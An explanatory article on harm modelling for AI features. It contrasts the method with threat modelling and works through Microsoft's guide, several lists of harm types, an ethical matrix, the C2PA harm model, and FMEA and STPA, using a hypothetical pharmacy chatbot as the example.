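# Harm modelling for AI features: finding out who can be hurt when nobody attacks the system

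## What is harm modelling, and how does it differ from looking for attackers?

Harm modelling means working out who a product feature could hurt, in what way, how badly and how often, and using the answers to decide what to fix. Teams that build AI features can start it before launch and continue afterwards. It is related to threat modelling, an older practice in which engineers list the ways someone could attack a system. The two overlap, but harm modelling deals mainly with harm that occurs when nobody is attacking the system.

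Suppose a pharmacy chain adds a chatbot, the pharmacy assistant, to its app. It answers questions about medicines and can order repeat prescriptions. The app's security is sound. A parent asks the assistant how much fever syrup to give a four-year-old. The pharmacy recently changed supplier, and the new syrup is twice as strong, but nobody has updated the product record from which the assistant takes its doses. The assistant answers ten millilitres, which was right for the old syrup but is double the right dose of the new one. The parent gives the child that amount, and the child falls ill. People often ask chatbots about their health. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), nearly one in five health conversations with the company's Copilot assistant involve people assessing their own symptoms.

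The child's illness is the *harm*. Harm means damage to a person, a group or society, including injury, distress, lost money or opportunity, lost rights and weakened institutions. The out-of-date record is a *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to harm. *List of Harms*, a course text adapted from Microsoft's framework, puts the two in separate columns, with "lacking accuracy" under hazards and "injury" under harms. The distinction is useful because a team can remove a hazard, but the harm happens in someone's home, where the team can't see it. One hazard can also lead to several harms. If the new syrup had been weaker than the old one, the same out-of-date record would have left a fever untreated.

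Parent and child are both *stakeholders*, people the feature affects whether or not they use it. The child, who never touched the app, is also a *third party*. Harm modelling produces a *harm model*, a written list of who could suffer, how, how badly and how often. Its security counterpart is the *threat model*, a list of what an attacker could do to a system. An *attacker* is someone who breaks into, tampers with or tricks the system itself. Security specialists also use "threat model" more loosely. Shostack explains in *Who Are “We”?* that it can mean just the adversary one has in mind, so "a network attacker" is a complete answer when someone asks what your threat model is.

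### Why a security review passes over the wrong dose

STRIDE, a widely taught checklist for threat modelling, goes back to *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a paper that urged every Microsoft product team to look for security threats at the design stage. Microsoft published it in an internal journal, and according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, outsiders could not read it for more than a decade. The letters stand for six threats, defined here following Rose-Hulman's one-page summary, *STRIDE*: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (modifying data), repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure (giving information to people with no right to it), denial of service (using up the resources a service needs) and elevation of privilege (letting people do things they have no authority to do).

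A reviewer could truthfully record no finding in any of the six categories for the fever syrup case. The parent used their own account, and the product record is exactly as the pharmacy's staff left it. Nobody disputes what the assistant answered, the answer went to the person who asked for it, the service was up, and the assistant stayed within its permissions. Tampering comes closest, because the record is wrong. But tampering violates integrity, which Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* defines as data changing only in appropriate ways and by appropriate people, and the problem here is that nobody changed the data.

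Threat modellers can find such a case too. The second of the four questions in Shostack's widely used framework is "what can go wrong", and a double dose is a valid answer. The gap between the two practices comes from habit and from the people the methods were built for. Shostack, who worked on the methods at Microsoft, writes that the company put technical participants and technical threats first, and that the concerns of the people affected seldom came up as a use case. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of medical devices to consider at the design stage how a fault could harm many patients. Microsoft's 2026 advice on threat modelling for AI, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, now counts over-reliance on wrong answers among the risks to look for. The remaining difference is that threat modellers start from the system and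 its defences, while harm modellers start from the people around it.

### Value sensitive design and the Microsoft guide

The idea of starting from the people is older than AI products. It comes from value sensitive design, an approach that brings human values such as privacy and fairness into technical design from the outset. Researchers have been developing this approach since the mid-1990s, according to *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017). An earlier account, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, divides stakeholders into direct stakeholders, who interact with the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who are everyone else its use affects. Designers often ignore the second group. The paper gives the example of computerised medical records, which designers often built around insurers, hospitals,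 doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients' privacy.

The procedure that Friedman and colleagues recommend is already close to a harm model. A team identifies the direct and indirect stakeholders, lists the benefits and harms for each group, works out which values these affect, and looks for conflicts between those values. Almost anyone can count as an indirect stakeholder, so the paper suggests giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. The child with the fever would have priority because the effect on them is strong.

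Microsoft turned this into an exercise for product teams. The head of its Ethics & Society group announced it in a post, *Responsible innovation*, along with a role-playing card game called Judgment Call and a method for deliberating with affected people called Community Jury. According to the post, teams needed the exercise because colleagues would assume they agreed about "harm" and later find out that they had meant quite different things by it. The post describes harms modelling (Microsoft uses the plural) as the "ethical equivalent" of threat modelling, but also as "more of an art than science".

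Microsoft's guide, *Foundations of assessing harm*, credits its questions about stakeholders to value sensitive design. It has four steps. First, the team states the purpose of the technology, which for the pharmacy assistant might be quick and correct answers about medicines. Second, it lists the use cases, such as checking a dose, asking whether two drugs mix or ordering a repeat prescription. Third, it lists the stakeholders, from the project's sponsors and builders to bystanders and marginalised groups, and asks what customers and non-customers value, how they should benefit and how the technology could harm them. Finally, the team writes down possible harms, using a list of harm types as a prompt, and judges how serious each could be. A companion page, *Types of harm*, gives severity, scale, probability and frequency as the factors for that judgement.

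Microsoft suggests four sentence templates for writing down harms, with blanks for the feature, the use, the stakeholder and the harm. The table paraphrases the templates and fills them in for the pharmacy assistant.

| Pattern | Form of the sentence | Filled in for the pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | If people use the feature for its purpose, a stakeholder could suffer a harm. | If customers order repeat prescriptions through the assistant, someone whose condition has changed could stay on a medicine that no doctor has reviewed. |
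| Unintended use | If a user tries the feature for some other purpose, a stakeholder could suffer a harm. | If a customer asks the assistant whether chest pain is serious, that customer could lose time before calling an ambulance. |
| System error | If the feature fails during a use, a stakeholder could suffer a harm. | If the assistant takes a dose from an out-of-date record, a child could receive twice the right amount. |
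| Misuse | A malicious person could use the feature to cause a stakeholder harm. | A controlling partner could use a shared family account to discover that someone is taking contraceptives. |

The patterns are useful because a team has to name both a person and an injury to fill in the blanks. "The assistant may be inaccurate" fits none of them because it names neither. The first pattern is probably the most clearly useful. In the repeat-prescription case, every component works, the customer does what the pharmacy hoped for, and nobody will ever file a bug report about it.

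Their weakness is that each sentence goes straight from the feature to the harm. The sentence about the sick child leaves out the parent, who believed the wrong dose on the screen and did not check it against the new label. A team that writes only the sentence in the table may correct the record and never ask why the parent trusted the dose. The patterns also don't sort cases cleanly. The assistant accurately reported what the database held, so someone could argue that the double dose belongs under intended use. The category matters little as long as the case gets onto the list.

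Microsoft's version relies less on empirical research than its source does. Friedman and colleagues hold that thinking about stakeholders "can only go so far" and pair it with interviews, surveys and observation. One person may complete Microsoft's harms modelling exercise alone, although Microsoft prefers that developers, designers, user researchers and business managers do it together. Microsoft's companion page lists talking to the people who might be harmed among the next steps, after the team has finished its harm model.

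### Does Microsoft still maintain it?

As far as its public pages show, Microsoft now offers harms modelling only in outline. In 2024 the overview page, also titled *Responsible innovation*, still presented the whole toolkit, including the card game and the jury, as an "early-stage practice" on which the company wanted feedback. By mid-2025 Microsoft had removed the game and the jury and cut harms modelling to a short entry. The entry described an "informal framework" and listed four broad areas of harm, but gave no steps or sentence patterns. By 2026 Microsoft had updated a product name elsewhere on the page but left the entry's wording unchanged, so it seems to be maintaining the page without developing the method there.

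Microsoft continues to do harm modelling under other names. Its *Tools and practices* page offers an impact assessment guide and a template in which teams list the stakeholders for each intended use, with the potential benefits and harms to each. This is nearly the same exercise as before. Microsoft's guidance for customers who build on OpenAI's models through its cloud service also makes identifying potential harms the first stage of the work. Its 2026 transparency report describes a central catalogue of risks, new threat modelling methods for AI agents, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses in the year to June 2026. One trigger for such a review is foreseeable use or misuse that could cause significant physical or psychological injury. Teams can still take the sentence patterns from the older guide, but Microsoft probably won't revise them for new kinds of product.

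### Where misuse ends and attack begins

The fourth pattern seems out of place because it involves a malicious person, the controlling partner, and threat modelling deals with malicious people. Why does this pattern belong in harm modelling, which concerns systems that nobody is attacking?

*Misuse* means using a working feature to hurt someone without attacking the system. Suppose the couple share a family account, and the partner opens the app with a password he is entitled to use and asks which prescriptions are due. The login is valid and the answer is correct. If she instead has her own account and he guesses the password, the harm to her is the same, but he has pretended to be someone else. That is spoofing, the S in STRIDE, and it belongs in the threat model.

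Better authentication would stop the man who guesses passwords, but it wouldn't protect the woman on the shared account from the man who already has one. A security team could do its job perfectly and still not think of what would protect her, which is a change to the feature itself. The pharmacy has to make that change, for instance by letting each adult keep a private medication list.

Shostack describes researchers who tried to threat-model a smart lock with intimate partner violence in mind and found that the standard techniques assume a trustworthy administrator. An abuser may be the administrator, or may demand the password from the person who is. He may also get a notification when the victim limits his access, so following the usual advice to set a sensible access policy can provoke violence. Spammers, bullies, trolls and makers of deepfakes also mostly operate within a product's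 rules. Shostack cites Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, as saying that this kind of abuse caused most of the harm during his time there. Although that is one executive's judgement about one social network, it is reason enough to examine misuse with a method that doesn't assume a break-in.

In its published classification of problems reported in its AI systems, Microsoft makes a similar distinction between security vulnerabilities, such as hidden instructions that make a model leak another user's data, and content-related issues, which include "malicious uses". But Microsoft sorts largely by consequence, so it counts a trick that only makes a model produce hateful text as a content issue. Under the definitions above, anyone who tricks the model is an attacker, whatever the model produces, and a person who simply asks for the hateful text and gets it is misusing the feature.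 Sorting by method helps show what to fix, because a model that resists tricks may still comply with a plain request.

Even when nobody attacks it, a feature can hurt people in four ways. It can state something false as fact, which specialists call a *hallucination* when a model does it. People can accept or act on a wrong answer, as the parent did with the syrup, which is called *over-reliance*. A conversation can give a user dangerous content, for example when a customer in despair asks about overdoses and the assistant treats the question as routine. And someone can misuse a working feature against another person, who may never have opened the app.

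## Who can be hurt, and how does a team list the ways?

To write a harm model, a team lists people and kinds of harm, then works out which harms could affect which people. The team can easily make the list of people too short, because the customer holding the phone comes to mind first.

### From the user outwards

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) contains ten prompts for finding stakeholders, and Microsoft advises teams to find at least one person or group for each. Six prompts cover direct stakeholders: end users, people the system evaluates or makes decisions about, its owners, its builders, the staff who oversee it, and malicious actors. The other four cover indirect stakeholders: bystanders, communities, people connected to other stakeholders (such as relatives), and regulators and civil society organisations. Microsoft counts a hospital patient as a direct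 stakeholder in software that predicts how long they will stay, even if they never use it. It adds that the category isn't very important, because the prompts are meant to bring a wide range of people to mind.

A team can reach much the same people by starting with the user and working outwards. With the pharmacy assistant, the user is the parent who asks about fever syrup. Next come the people the output is about, such as the child, or the woman whose prescriptions her partner looks up on the shared account. Other people receive the output second-hand. If the parent texts "ten millilitres" to a babysitter, the babysitter gives the syrup without having seen the question or any caution that came with the answer. Workers have to act on what the assistant does. A pharmacist fills the repeat orders it places, and counter staff deal with the customers it sends. Bystanders may have no connection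 with the pharmacy, such as a cyclist hit by a driver who took an antihistamine without reading a warning about drowsiness. Harm can also fall on a whole group, such as customers whose language the assistant handles badly, or on society, if enough bad answers lead people to distrust pharmacists' advice as well as the assistant's.

Microsoft's worked example, an invented hospital system called HEROS, shows why it helps to keep these roles separate. HEROS predicts how long surgery patients will stay so that staff can allocate beds. One member of the imaginary team suggests that patients are the end users, but a colleague objects that nurses and administrators operate the system. The colleague is right, and the distinction matters for safety because a nurse can overrule an implausible prediction, while the patient learns only that someone else needs the bed.

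### Vulnerable people and vulnerable moments

The HEROS team lists emergency surgery patients and scheduled surgery patients as separate stakeholders. Predictions for emergency patients are less accurate because their injuries vary more and some arrive without a medical history. The staff who read those predictions may also be under more stress. Emergency patients are vulnerable because of their situation, which people of any age, income or ethnicity could be in.

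People can also be hurt because of the group they belong to. Microsoft gives the example of patients from low-income backgrounds who tended to go home early for financial reasons. A system that learned from their records could predict short stays for similar patients even when they are seriously ill. A *vulnerable user* is someone whose age, health, situation or language makes the same output more dangerous for them than for most people.

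Even a minor error, such as the wrong opening hours for a pharmacy, can be dangerous in some situations. Most customers who find the pharmacy closed lose half an hour, but one who has run out of insulin at the start of a long weekend could end up in hospital.

Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) names individuals in crisis, alongside children and marginalised communities, as people who might be at heightened risk. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), the form that accompanies the company's guide, is narrower on this point. Teams name demographic groups in the fairness section and record under misuse whether the consequences differ for marginalised groups. A team that only fills in the boxes could consider older customers carefully and never think of the person without insulin, who may be twenty-five. One remedy is to ask when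 a bad answer would most hurt each stakeholder on the list.

Teams fill in the template's table of stakeholders, benefits and harms separately for each intended use, which makes sense because ordering a repeat prescription and asking about a dose can hurt different people. Later pages cover predictable failures, misuse, and uses that nobody designed or tested the system for. Finally, the team lists all the harms in one table, adds its first ideas for reducing each, and discusses whatever remains with its reviewers. Microsoft wants teams to update the assessment at least once a year, and whenever they add a use or approach a new release stage.

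Microsoft's guide puts both hacking and honest mistakes under misuse, so the category mixes attacks on the system with harmful uses of a working feature. Teams that keep a separate threat model have to sort one from the other afterwards.

### Three lists of harm types

Most methods supply a list of harm types as a prompt, because an empty column headed "potential harms" gives a team nothing to start from. The list that accompanies Microsoft's older harms modelling guide has four main headings: injury, denial of consequential services, infringement on human rights, and erosion of social and democratic structures. These headings cover about forty entries, each with questions and an example. For physical injury, teams consider how a failure would affect people and at what point a human could intervene. The example is an automatic door that doesn't detect a wheelchair during an evacuation.

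The entries range from video games that keep players hooked to toxic waste from discarded devices, but many name a cause rather than a harm. For example, "inadequate fail-safes" is a hazard, and the harm is what happens to someone trapped behind a door when the fail-safe doesn't work.

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, built their list from published research. A database search gave them 85 papers. They added 125 more sources by following citations and searching the output of other organisations, then discarded 38, which left 172. They labelled each description of harm in these sources and merged the labels until they had five types:

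- Allocative harms deprive already disadvantaged groups of opportunities, resources or information, as when advertisers use race to decide who sees a housing advert.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups. One study in the review found word error rates in speech recognition of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.
- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people or someone's control over their own life. They include stalking, loss of privacy and damage to health.
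- Representational harms stereotype, demean or erase social groups.
- Social system harms affect whole societies, for example through election interference, worse working conditions or pollution.

This list covers inequality well but is surprisingly weak on injury. Representational harm has six sub-types, which the researchers took from earlier work on image tagging. Interpersonal harm has only four, although they started with 66 labels for it and 14 for representational harm. Bodily injury therefore shares a sub-type, "diminished health and well-being", with distress, misgendering and damaged reputations. A pharmacy would want finer distinctions. The definitions of allocative and quality-of-service harm also require some groups to fare worse than others, so an error that hurts all customers equally fits neither.

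Shelby and colleagues also acknowledge that their sources are mainly academic, mostly reflect Eurocentric views, and leave out the work of community campaigners. They warn that a list can narrow the imagination of the people who use it. Their list also predates most of what researchers now know about long conversations with chatbots, because they finished charting their sources in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

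Anthropic's list, from April 2025, is much shorter, with five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic and societal impacts, and impacts on individual autonomy, meaning people's freedom to make their own decisions. For each, the company considers factors such as the harm's likelihood, scale and duration, who is affected, and how much the technology contributes to it. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, staff use the framework as a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system.

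Anthropic's main worked example is a feature that lets its models operate a computer. Staff considered which software a model might control, and identified the risks of fraud through banking platforms and phishing through communication tools. They responded with stricter enforcement thresholds and a privacy-protecting way of summarising usage to detect harm. Malicious users cause most of these harms. The second example is a model that refuses harmless requests. Anthropic reports that it cut unnecessary refusals by 45% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such refusals belong in a harm model too, because a parent who gets no answer about a dose of medicine may guess.

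The table tries out the three lists on harms from the pharmacy assistant.

| List | A child's double dose | Warnings missing in one language | Wrong opening hours for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Injury | Injury, or "digital divide" under denial of services | No clear place |
| Shelby and colleagues | Interpersonal (diminished health and well-being) | Quality of service | No clear place |
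| Anthropic | Physical | Physical | Economic, if a customer loses money |

The middle column matters most in practice. A team using Shelby and colleagues' list would compare how well the assistant works in each language, because that is what "quality of service" means. Anthropic's five headings would not lead a team to make that comparison, although the team could file the injury under one of them once someone had found it. Microsoft's impact assessment guide has a prompt about quality of service and mentions people who use a system in their second language. The pharmacy could sensibly take the questions from Microsoft's list and add quality of service from Shelby and colleagues and autonomy from Anthropic. Combining the lists takes little work, and a list can prompt useful questions even if its categories aren't right.

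### The ethical matrix

To bring the people and the harms together, the team can use an *ethical matrix*, a grid with stakeholders in the rows and a system's problem behaviours in the columns. Each cell lists the harms that the behaviour could do to that stakeholder. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, trace the idea to Mepham, who developed it to assess biotechnology in food production, and to Gunn and O'Neil, who adapted it for data science. Unlike a plain list, the grid makes gaps visible, so someone has to decide whether a cell is empty because there is no harm or because nobody has thought about it.

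ECHO is a procedure for filling such a matrix early in development. Tantalaki and colleagues tried it on two uses of AI, diagnosing disease and hiring staff. Their columns were five kinds of bias that can enter a system at different stages:

- Representation bias: the training data leave out part of the population.
- Measurement bias: developers use a poor stand-in for the thing they want to measure.
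- Algorithmic bias: design choices produce more errors for some groups.
- Evaluation bias: unrepresentative test data hide such errors.
- Deployment bias: people use the system in a setting for which nobody designed it.

The language model GPT-4 did much of the preparation. The researchers showed it a list of stakeholders for a loan application, and it proposed stakeholders for diagnosis and hiring. They cut its overlong lists to four each: the patient or applicant, marginalised groups of patients or applicants, the developer, and the healthcare institution or company. GPT-4 also drafted short scenarios for all 40 combinations of use, stakeholder and bias, which the researchers refined. ECHO did not test whether software of this kind finds harms that people would miss.

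The human judges were 251 students at two European universities, mostly computer scientists aged 18 to 25. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, each student read two scenarios and chose up to two harms per question from Shelby and colleagues' list. The researchers had removed the social system harms from the list because they found these too diffuse to trace to particular design decisions. GPT-4 answered the same questions as an additional judge. A harm went into the matrix if at least half the judges of a scenario chose it. If no harm reached half, the most popular choice went in, along with any near-ties.

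For patients, the judges most often chose diminished health and well-being under every kind of bias, though it tied with lost opportunities for evaluation bias. The share choosing diminished health and well-being ranged from 47% for deployment bias to 80% for algorithmic bias. For job applicants, the judges most often chose lost opportunities, with 72% choosing it for evaluation bias. For marginalised groups of patients, they mostly chose stereotyping, which reached 79% when the system relied on a poor stand-in measure.

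Most people already know that bad diagnosis endangers health and that bad hiring software deprives people of jobs. Knowing how the harms differ between kinds of bias would be more useful, because it could show a team which stage of development to examine for which harm. The evidence for such differences is thin, with only about 16 answers per scenario. For each of the eight stakeholders, the researchers tested whether the harms that judges chose varied with the kind of bias. The result was clear only for marginalised groups of patients (p = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about once in a thousand tries). Four more stakeholders passed only because the researchers set their threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05, and three did not pass.

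Some cells have very little support. The final matrix for hiring includes technology-facilitated violence as a harm to developers whose training data are unrepresentative, although only 12% of the judges, about two people, had chosen it. Another cell applies a harm meant for people to an organisation. The judges often chose "diminished health and well-being" for the healthcare institution, and the researchers interpreted this as damage to its reputation.

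Tantalaki and colleagues present their results as exploratory, and the matrices are best read as a record of what briefed students expect to go wrong. They did not compare those expectations with actual harm from real systems, or ask patients, doctors or recruiters to judge the scenarios. A product team can borrow the format without relying on the percentages.

### A matrix for the pharmacy assistant

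The pharmacy can label its columns with behaviours that its staff would recognise, rather than with kinds of bias. Suppose the app answers in English, with Polish as a second language. Customers who use it in Polish get their own row, as emergency patients did in the hospital example, because the assistant may work less well for them and their circumstances differ. The labels on their medicines are in English.

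| | Gives a false or outdated fact | Leaves out a warning | Treats a dangerous question as routine | Shows prescriptions to anyone on the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who asks | Wasted trip; guilt after hurting a child | Bad reaction to a mix of drugs | Overdose; late call for an ambulance | – |
| Person the medicine is for | Double dose | Bad reaction to a medicine that a relative gives them | Late treatment when a relative asks for them | Control or violence by a partner |
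| Pharmacy staff | Abuse from customers | Blame for advice they never gave | Distress after a customer's death | Confrontation with a partner at the counter |
| Customers using Polish | Error that they can't check against the label | Injury that English-speaking customers avoid | Crisis that the assistant fails to recognise | Loss of privacy to the relative who set up the account |

Most cells are still too vague to act on, so the team can expand them with Microsoft's sentence patterns. Six statements from the matrix might read:

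1. If the assistant gives out-of-date opening hours, a customer could travel to a closed pharmacy and have to come back another day.
2. If the assistant takes the dose of a fever syrup from an out-of-date record, a child could receive twice the right amount and fall ill.
3. If the assistant leaves warnings out of its Polish answers that it includes in English, a customer on blood thinners could take ibuprofen and suffer internal bleeding.
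4. If a customer in despair asks how many tablets are dangerous and the assistant treats this as an ordinary question about doses, the customer could use the answer to take an overdose.
5. A controlling partner could use the shared family account to discover that a woman is taking contraceptives, and punish her for it.
6. If the assistant announces that a medicine is ready when it is out of stock, counter staff could face abuse from the customers who come to collect it.

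The team would probably have missed the sixth statement without a row for staff. The first statement groups the customer who has run out of insulin with customers who only make a wasted trip. The team may want to write the insulin case separately, since it is much rarer and far more serious. The third is a guess until someone checks it. A tester could ask the assistant the same hundred questions in both languages and count the warnings, which might take an afternoon.

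The matrix has no row for society, and adding one would not help much, because a single pharmacy can determine little about how its chatbot affects public trust in medicine. The matrix also starts from the behaviours without explaining what causes them. Safety engineers look for those causes with methods such as failure mode and effects analysis.

### A harm model in public

One real example is the harm model of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of mainly technology and media companies that includes Microsoft, Adobe, Google, the BBC and OpenAI. C2PA writes a technical standard for records, known publicly as Content Credentials, that are attached to a photo or video and show where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. Part of the standard's purpose is to help people cope with AI-generated media, but it is not itself an AI feature.

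*Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) is a first-hand account of the work by two members of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that supports people who use video to document abuses. WITNESS joined C2PA at its start in 2021 and argued for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it now co-chairs. The task force produces both a threat model and a harm model of the C2PA standard, and WITNESS leads the work on harm.

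The task force adapted Microsoft's list of harm types and combined it with a human rights assessment method from BSR, an advisory organisation. According to C2PA, its members and in-house experts made the first ratings, and before version 1.0 they consulted outside groups, especially communities that similar technologies had already affected. WITNESS has also held regional consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. In the first edition, C2PA separated early adoption from wide adoption. The distinction matters because a photo without Content Credentials may start to look suspicious once most people use them.

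Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory count 38 potential harms in the current model. For each, the task force gives a precedent or example and rates severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and the extra impact on vulnerable groups. The precedent for one of these harms, language discrimination, comes from Myanmar. Many people there kept using a typeface incompatible with the international standard for encoding text, which caused technical problems for companies offering apps in the country.

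In C2PA's (2024) table, seven harms have the top rating on all five counts. Five concern people and small news organisations that can't or won't use Content Credentials, so others may ignore or disbelieve their genuine footage. The other two are overconfidence in the technical signals and the lack of any way to contest a misleading result. All seven can happen without an attacker, and the harm to people without credentials gets worse as the standard succeeds.

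The effects of the harm model are harder to establish. In its list of responses, C2PA (2024) points to two changes in the standard. Since version 1.3, software can include translations in the records, so more people can read them in their own language. Since version 2.0, the entries that C2PA calls controlled assertions can't contain explicit personal information. Under the advice to software makers, creators should opt in and see a preview of what the record will reveal. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory say that this advice directly addresses privacy concerns from the harm model, which is the clearest link between the model and a result. For other harms, C2PA had only promised a response. For example, it had yet to write its guidance on supporting older devices.

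One change, though, may make signing harder for some of the people whom the task force had already identified as most at risk. Earlier versions of the standard let software sign a record on behalf of a person or organisation without appearing on any approved list. From version 2.0, software has to be on a list of trusted signers that C2PA manages. C2PA acknowledges in its harm model that this may raise barriers for small organisations and individuals who want to sign their own material, but it made the change anyway.

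Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory think it is too early to tell whether C2PA will prioritise the recommended measures over commercial pressure. Much of the protection is also in guidance that software makers can ignore. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, similarly says that a company's implementation could override some of C2PA's privacy safeguards. In June 2025 C2PA was still developing a certification programme for products. WITNESS was pressing for an independent body alongside it that could recommend withdrawing certificates from products that meet the technical rules but violate human rights.

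## What do safety engineers' methods find that a list of harm types misses?

Safety engineers have spent decades working out how failures happen and whether anyone would notice them in time. AI researchers have borrowed two of their methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists how each part of a system can fail and what would happen as a result. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team looks for decisions that are unsafe in some circumstances, even when no part has failed.

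### Scoring a failure with FMEA

Engineers used FMEA on military equipment as early as the 1940s, and later on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) breaks the method into seven steps. The table applies these steps to the fever syrup, with invented scores.

| Step | Entry for the pharmacy assistant | Score (1 to 10) |
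|---|---|---|
| 1. List a function | Tell customers the dose of a medicine | |
| 2. Say how it could go wrong | The assistant gives the dose for a strength that the pharmacy no longer sells | |
| 3. Describe the effect and score its severity | A child receives twice the right amount and falls ill | 8 |
| 4. Find the cause and score how often it occurs | Nobody updates the product record after a change of supplier | 3 |
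| 5. List the existing checks and score detection | Staff compare the records with the stock once a year | 9 |
| 6. Multiply the scores | 8 × 3 × 9 = 216 | |
| 7. Recommend an action | Compare every delivery with its record, and block dose answers if the strengths differ | |

The product is the *risk priority number*, which ranges from 1 to 1,000, and teams deal with the highest numbers first. A high detection score has to mean that a failure is hard to detect, because otherwise a better check would raise the risk priority number. Rismani and colleagues word the scale the other way round, from least to most likely to be detected. If the pharmacy starts checking every delivery, the detection score might fall from 9 to 2 and the product from 216 to 48. The severity stays at 8, because a double dose would harm the child just as much.

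Multiplying the scores is questionable, since an 8 for severity need not be twice as bad as a 4. The detection score is useful even if a team doesn't multiply it, because none of the factors in Microsoft's harms modelling guidance leads a team to work out who would notice a wrong dose. In the syrup case, the first person to notice would probably be the parent of a sick child.

The pharmacy's matrix already included the double dose. FMEA identifies the cause and the missing check, which the pharmacy needs to know before it can fix the problem.

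### The wrong tablets, with nothing broken

FMEA suits the fever syrup because someone failed to update a record. The assistant can also hurt people when everyone has done their job.

Suppose a woman takes tablets for high blood pressure. Her doctor has authorised six months of repeat prescriptions, and the assistant orders each one when it falls due, using a list that the pharmacy copies from the surgery every night. On Tuesday morning she tells the doctor she has been feeling faint, and the doctor halves her dose. That afternoon the assistant orders next month's tablets at the old dose, because its list was copied the night before and the surgery sends no message when a dose changes. She assumes the new box contains the new dose, takes the tablets, faints on the stairs and breaks her wrist.

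The nightly copy ran on time, the assistant ordered what was on its list, and the pharmacist supplied what it ordered. A thorough FMEA might catch the problem if someone counted a day-old list as a failure. But the pharmacy chose to copy the list once a night, so a team looking for breakdowns could easily miss the problem.

STPA grew out of this kind of problem. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains that methods that analysed a system part by part struggled with the new hazards that came with software and more complex technology. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system, including the people in it. She and Thomas later used that idea to develop STPA, which has four steps.

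The team begins with *losses*, outcomes that stakeholders can't accept, such as an injury to a patient. It then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses. Here the hazard is that a patient has tablets at a dose the doctor has withdrawn. The team also draws a boundary around whatever it can control. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a roofing company, which can put fences on the roof it is repairing but not on the neighbour's. The pharmacy can change its app, its assistant and its staff's procedures, but not the surgery's software.

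The next step is to make a *control diagram*. A *controller* is a person, organisation or program that makes decisions about something else. It sends *control actions*, such as orders, and receives *feedback* about the results. Each controller also relies on a representation of the thing it controls, which for software may be only a row in a database. Analysts usually draw these elements as boxes and arrows with the highest authority at the top, but a table can hold the same information.

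| Controller | Control action | What it acts on | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Sets or changes the dose | The surgery's prescription list | Symptoms and test results at appointments |
| Assistant | Orders the next month's tablets | The pharmacist's list of jobs | A copy of the surgery's list, once a night |
| Pharmacist | Checks the order and supplies the tablets | The patient's supply at home | The order, and the same nightly copy |

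The last column shows two problems. Nothing reaches the assistant between one night and the next, and the pharmacist checks the order against the same copy the assistant used, so that check can't catch this mistake. A manager who knew only that "a pharmacist checks every order" would probably have been reassured.

In the third step the team goes through the control actions and looks for circumstances in which each would be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists four possibilities to consider every time. For a repeat order they might be:

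- The assistant doesn't order, and someone with epilepsy runs out of tablets.
- It orders when it shouldn't, for example at the old dose after the doctor has changed it.
- It orders at the wrong time, so that a patient has a week without medicine or a second box in the cupboard.
- It carries on for too long, and a patient keeps taking something that the doctor meant to stop.

The team writes each *unsafe control action* as a full sentence. For the second possibility it might write: "The assistant orders tablets at the old dose when the doctor has changed the dose since the last nightly copy, so the patient has tablets at a withdrawn dose." The sentence includes the controller, the action, the circumstances and the hazard, and shows that the danger comes from acting rather than from failing to act.

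Finally, the team works out *loss scenarios*, the ways the unsafe action could happen. The assistant's record could be out of date, the surgery's feedback could be missing, or the assistant could be following a bad rule, such as ordering on the due date whatever has happened since. Each scenario leads to a safety requirement. The obvious one is that the assistant must get the current dose from the surgery before it orders. If the surgery's software can't provide that, the pharmacy can change something on its own side of the boundary, such as having the assistant show the patient the dose and ask whether the doctor has changed it.

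The pharmacy's sentence for Microsoft's intended-use pattern, about a patient on an unreviewed medicine, described a similar case. A team that wrote it might require a doctor's review every six months. That would not have helped the woman with the broken wrist, because her doctor had reviewed her tablets a few hours before the assistant ordered the wrong ones.

### Can product teams use these methods?

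The early evidence consists of practitioners' first impressions. Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The participants described how they already handled such risks, then gave their initial reactions to FMEA and STPA. The researchers concluded that both methods could provide useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. They also summarise a more pessimistic earlier study of eight people by Martelaro and colleagues, which found that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning systems and that teams lacked incentives to use them.

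The 2022 interviews show that people in these jobs were interested, but the participants were reacting to a description, so the interviews can't show whether a team would finish an analysis or find anything with it. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers, although engineers would have to supply much of the detail for a control diagram.

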